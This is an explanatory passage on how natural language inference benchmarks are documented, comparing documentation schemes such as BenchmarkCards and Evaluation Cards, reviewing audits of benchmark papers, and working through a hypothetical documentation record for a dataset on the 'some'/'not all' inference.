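BenchmarkCards, a scheme from 2024, describe a benchmark's purpose, methods and risks. Before that, developers often had to read a benchmark's code or its paper to find out what it did. Filling in the cards by hand takes a lot of work, so Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Benchmark Card*, automated it:

1. Programs collect information from a catalogue of benchmarks, the benchmark's page on the Hugging Face website and its paper.
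2. A language model drafts the card, and another tool adds possible risks.
3. The system splits the draft into single statements and finds the source text relevant to each. It then scores every statement from 0 (the source contradicts it) to 1 (the source supports it). Statements with low scores go back to a language model or to a person for correction.

The third step uses NLI, with the source text as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. It checks whether a card is accurate but not whether it is complete. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that is mainly in English and Spanish, with a few questions about Portuguese. A card that lists only Portuguese would pass. Similarly, a card for an NLI dataset could correctly report that annotators agreed on 95% of the labels but omit that a hypothesis-only model scored 90%. The system also cannot find that score if nobody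 ran the baseline.

A separate scheme for healthcare, also called BenchmarkCards, lists the assumptions behind a benchmark. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* with a study in which language models identified 95% of medical conditions from complete descriptions. When members of the public described the symptoms in conversation with the models, the figure was 34%. The benchmark's designers list their assumptions in one column, for instance that every example contains all the information needed. Someone who wants to use the results notes in another column whether each assumption holds in their own setting. This would work for NLI too. A dataset's designers might assume that "some" suggests "not all", which is reasonable for everyday conversation but probably not for a program that checks contracts.

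Evaluation Cards are the newest and broadest scheme. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) designed them in *Evaluation Cards* so that readers could compare scores from leaderboards, papers and company announcements, which report them in incompatible ways. The cards combine information about the benchmark, the model and each test run. The framework behind them draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. One of its questions is how far "non-target factors (format effects, shortcuts, confounders)" might influence scores, and the maker of a diagnostic set needs to answer a very similar question.

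However, the cards get their information about benchmarks from Hofmann and colleagues' system, which has no separate field for the answer. The nearest fields are "limitations" and "validation", and "validation" covers quality control and reproducibility.

| Scheme | Main subject | Does it ask for evidence that the items test the phenomenon? |
|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Whose language and whose labels the data contains | Not directly. The answer could go under "limitations" |
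| Datasheets | How and why the makers built the dataset | Not directly |
| Data Cards | A summary for different kinds of reader | Not directly |
| BenchmarkCards, including the automated version | What the benchmark does and how it is scored | Only through general fields such as "limitations" |
| Healthcare BenchmarkCards | Assumptions about how people will use a model | It asks about the match with real use, not about cues |
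| Evaluation Cards | Benchmark, model and test run together | The framework does, but the card has no separate field for it |

A reasonable way to document an NLI dataset is to describe the people and texts in a data statement and add a page with the results of the validity checks.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks gives an idea of how often papers report such evidence. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers that mention benchmarks and language models, and 29 experts coded the papers that introduced a new benchmark.

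| What the paper contains | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of phenomena that researchers define in different ways or don't define clearly. The 53.4% is also a looser count than it sounds, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' needs better. The share that tested for cues must be lower, although the review doesn't count it separately.

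The review's figures are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, which is moderate. The review also covers all kinds of benchmarks, from coding to medicine, so the figures for NLI datasets could differ.

### The checklist, applied to NLI

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 27 items under eight headings. Many of them apply to NLI with little change:

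- **Subtypes.** Measure the parts of the phenomenon separately. A presupposition set should have one score for possessives and another for "only".
- **Unrelated skills.** Test what else an item requires, such as knowing that a MacBook is a laptop, and check whether the answer format affects the scores.
- **Reading the answers.** Check the program that converts replies into labels. It should recognise "The second sentence follows" as entailment.
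- **Reused data.** If the items come from an older dataset, describe its known weaknesses and report scores on both versions. A set built from SNLI captions inherits some of SNLI's habits.
- **Contamination.** Keep some items unpublished, and find out whether the source texts are in common training data.
- **Statistics.** Justify the number of items, report uncertainty for every main score, and use a measure that reflects real disagreement among readers.
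- **Errors.** Read the model's mistakes and see whether they go with something other than the phenomenon, such as long sentences.

None of the 27 checklist items explicitly covers whether a model can get the right answer without handling the phenomenon. The error analysis comes closest, but it starts from wrong answers, so it can miss cues that lead a model to right ones. The maker of an NLI dataset should add two items to the checklist, one for partial-input scores and one for the cues found in the data.

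Bean and colleagues also apply the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It does well on definition and quality control, but its makers did no error analysis and held no problems back. Models later scored noticeably lower on a set of similar new problems, probably because some of the originals had leaked into training data. The checklist would have prompted the makers to hold some problems back at the start, when this was easy to do. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend using the checklist early, then publishing it as an appendix that explains every checklist item skipped.

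### How completely makers fill in the forms

Reuel and colleagues scored the documentation of 635 benchmarks against 28 fields. The median score was 10.7%, equivalent to three fields. The fields for the score and scoring type were nearly always filled in, but the fields that explain what the score means were mostly empty.

Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card from the automated system, which supplies many of the fields. For the others, the information may exist in a paper that the system hadn't processed. The low median therefore shows how little of the information a reader can find in one place, but not that the makers never wrote it down.

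The public record also lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length, for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Without these settings, readers can't explain why scores disagree. For the model QwQ-32B on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one source reports 76.4 and another 12.0. A difference that large could come from the prompt, a length limit that cut off the model's reasoning, or the program that read the answers, but it is unlikely to come from the model's knowledge.

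Nayeem and Rafiei's October 2026 audit, *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, looked more closely at 16 resources: 11 text benchmarks and five collections of images with text. None of them is an NLI dataset. Two annotators read the public documentation for each resource. For each topic, they gave the resource 0 points if its documentation didn't mention the topic, 1 if it did, and 2 if a reader could check the information, for instance in a data field or a scoring rule.

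| Topic | Mentioned | In a form that readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content came from | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Whom or what the results apply to | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Who the annotators were | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Spelling, date and unit conventions | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| How scoring treats different forms of a right answer | 12 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The zeros partly reflect a strict standard, since a good paragraph about the annotators would still get only 1 point. But seven resources didn't mention their annotators at all, and in NLI the annotators often decide what the right answer is.

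A documented scoring rule can still reject correct answers. The scoring program for DROP, a reading test in the audit, is public. When Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote correct answers with a different spelling, date format or time format, the share that the program accepted as exact matches fell from 100% to 33%. They tried few answers, so the size of the drop is uncertain (95% interval: 36 to 92 points). The problem is smaller in NLI because it has only two or three labels.

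### Publishing the results for every item

A documentation form covers only what the dataset's maker thought to check. Publishing each model's answer to each item lets other people look for problems the maker missed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should become normal practice. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds 10.7 million answers from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

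One of its analyses uses simple deduction problems from bAbI, an older collection of reasoning tasks. A typical problem states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The analysis grouped about 1,000 such items by which models got them right. One group consisted of all 240 items with the answer "sheep", another contained nearly all the "wolf" items, and the third contained nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items. If the items all tested deduction equally, the grouping should not have depended on the animal.

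Some models therefore seem to favour certain animals as answers, regardless of the problem. We can't tell from the grouping how much of a model's score comes from this preference, but nobody could have noticed the preference from the average scores. A similar analysis of IMPPRES might have revealed the trouble with "exactly" sooner, because the items with that word would probably have grouped together.

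A simpler check is to compare each item's results with the models' scores on the rest of the set. Stronger models should usually do better on an item than weaker ones. When the reverse happens, the item may have a wrong label or a second reading. The same paper found items like this in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and some even in MMLU-Pro, its expert-reviewed successor.

The main objection is that publishing items makes contamination worse. The paper argues that developers can filter out test items more easily if they know them, and that dataset makers can delay publication or withhold some items. Filtering only works if developers do it, and it doesn't help much with a template-based set, because a filter wouldn't catch new items made from the same templates. Keeping some templates private protects those sets better.

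Compiling a file of item-level results takes little extra work, because the answers already exist once a model has been tested. For each item in an NLI dataset, the file needs to include the premise and hypothesis, their paradigm and condition, every stored label, the readers' votes, the exact prompt, the model version and settings, the model's full reply, and the label that the scoring program extracted from that reply.

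### An example record

Suppose a team has built an English dataset of 60 paradigms, with ten pairs each, to test whether models infer "not all" from "some". In the table, "some" stands for a sentence like "Some of the guests left", "possibly all" for "Some, and possibly all, of the guests left", and so on.

| Type | Premise | Hypothesis | Pragmatic label | Logical label | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
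| target | some | not all | entailment | neutral | 60 |
| target | some | all | contradiction | neutral | 60 |
| control | possibly all | not all | neutral | neutral | 60 |
| control | possibly all | all | neutral | neutral | 60 |
| control | every one | not all | contradiction | contradiction | 60 |
| control | every one | all | entailment | entailment | 60 |
| control | possibly all | at least one | entailment | entailment | 60 |
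| control | possibly all | none | contradiction | contradiction | 60 |
| control | not one | at least one | contradiction | contradiction | 60 |
| control | not one | none | entailment | entailment | 60 |

The rest of the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | In a plain statement, "some" suggests "not all" unless the text cancels the suggestion |
| Exclusions | "Some" in questions, conditionals and negated sentences; "some" meaning "a certain" ("Some man called"); other scales, such as "warm" and "hot" |
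| Source of items | 40 paradigms from eight templates by two linguists; 20 from edited passages in town council minutes |
| Label counts | Pragmatic: 240 entailment, 240 contradiction, 120 neutral. Logical: 180, 180 and 240 |
| Label procedure | The definition supplies both labels. For each of the 120 target pairs, ten British adults chose whether someone who says the premise would normally mean that the hypothesis is true, false or neither. Two other linguists labelled the 480 controls without seeing the intended labels |
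| Agreement | Targets: 84% of answers matched the pragmatic label (chance-corrected agreement between readers: 0.58). For 7 pairs, all from the council minutes, most readers chose "neither". Controls: both linguists confirmed 475 of 480 labels |
| Partial-input scores, pragmatic labels | Majority class: 40%. Hypothesis only: 39%. Premise only: 49%. Best possible from the quantifier alone: 40% and 50% |
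| Partial-input scores, logical labels | Best possible from either quantifier alone: 60%, against a majority class of 40%. **Trained baselines not run** |
| Cues found | In version 1.0, every premise with "possibly" had the label neutral. In version 1.1, half of them do, but every pair that is neutral under the pragmatic labels still has "possibly" in its premise |
| Repairs | Added the last four conditions in the table; replaced one ambiguous template and had its pairs relabelled; marked the 7 disputed pairs so that users can report scores with and without them |
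| Intended uses | Testing whether a model draws this inference from plain English statements, with a separate score for each condition |
| Unsupported uses | Training; a single overall score; claims about other scales, other languages or implicature in general |
| Contamination | Sentences are new, except for the council minutes, which are online. Another 200 pairs from unpublished templates remain private |
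| Version and contact | Version 1.1, December 2026 (version 1.0 had 360 pairs). The maintainer answers questions on the dataset's issue page |

The entry about cues shows anyone who finds an old result for version 1.0 why it isn't comparable with a new one. Version 1.0 had only the first six conditions, and a model given only the premises could have scored 67% on it, twice the majority-class baseline of 33%, by answering "neutral" whenever the premise contained "possibly". The four new conditions reduced that advantage to ten points.

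The five labels that the linguists didn't confirm all came from one template. It paired "Every one of the boxes weighed ten kilos" with "All of the boxes weighed ten kilos", and the second sentence can also mean that the boxes weighed ten kilos together. If the documentation records this cause as well as the number of unconfirmed labels, other dataset makers will know to avoid verbs like "weigh".

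The team also records why it advises against a single overall score. A model that never infers "not all" from "some" gets both target conditions wrong and everything else right, and scores 80% on the pragmatic labels. A model that always draws the inference, even after "and possibly all", gets the first two control conditions wrong and also scores 80%. Only the scores by condition distinguish these models. With 60 pairs per condition, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the true margin is wider because 40 of the pairs come from eight templates.

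A researcher who wants to use the logical labels can see from the words "not run" that nobody has used a trained model to check them for further cues, and can run that test first.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of dataset documentation forms say that people fill them in with as little thought as possible. Model cards, which are similar forms for trained models, provide some evidence for this. Hofmann and colleagues cite a study in which only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those used identical text. Reuel and colleagues say that forms and checklists duplicate work teams have already done elsewhere, and that few people have adopted this kind of documentation. A long form can also make a weak dataset look carefully made.

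Supporters reply that a form makes omissions visible. McMillan-Major and Bender say that missing information is no reason to skip the document, as long as the gap is marked. Evaluation Cards apply the same idea automatically, by showing which fields are empty without grading the benchmark. None of the audits above compares datasets made with and without a form, so they don't show whether forms lead to better items.

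Some answers in a dataset's documentation are easier to check than others. A maker can copy a paragraph about risks from another card, and nobody can easily prove it wrong, but anyone with the items can check a premise-only score by training a model and comparing the result. The wording of the question also matters. A maker can answer "Did you check for artifacts?" with a quick yes, but answering "What did a hypothesis-only model score, and what is the majority-class baseline?" means giving two numbers or admitting that nobody ran the test. For a diagnostic set, a one-page record of answers to specific questions like this is likely to be more useful than a complete but general form.

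Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences could require a card with every new benchmark. Dataset makers would then fill in more fields, but they might also copy more text. Since venues set and revise their own rules, makers should read the current call for papers before choosing a format. They can keep the validity results on a separate page, which will fit any format the venue requires.
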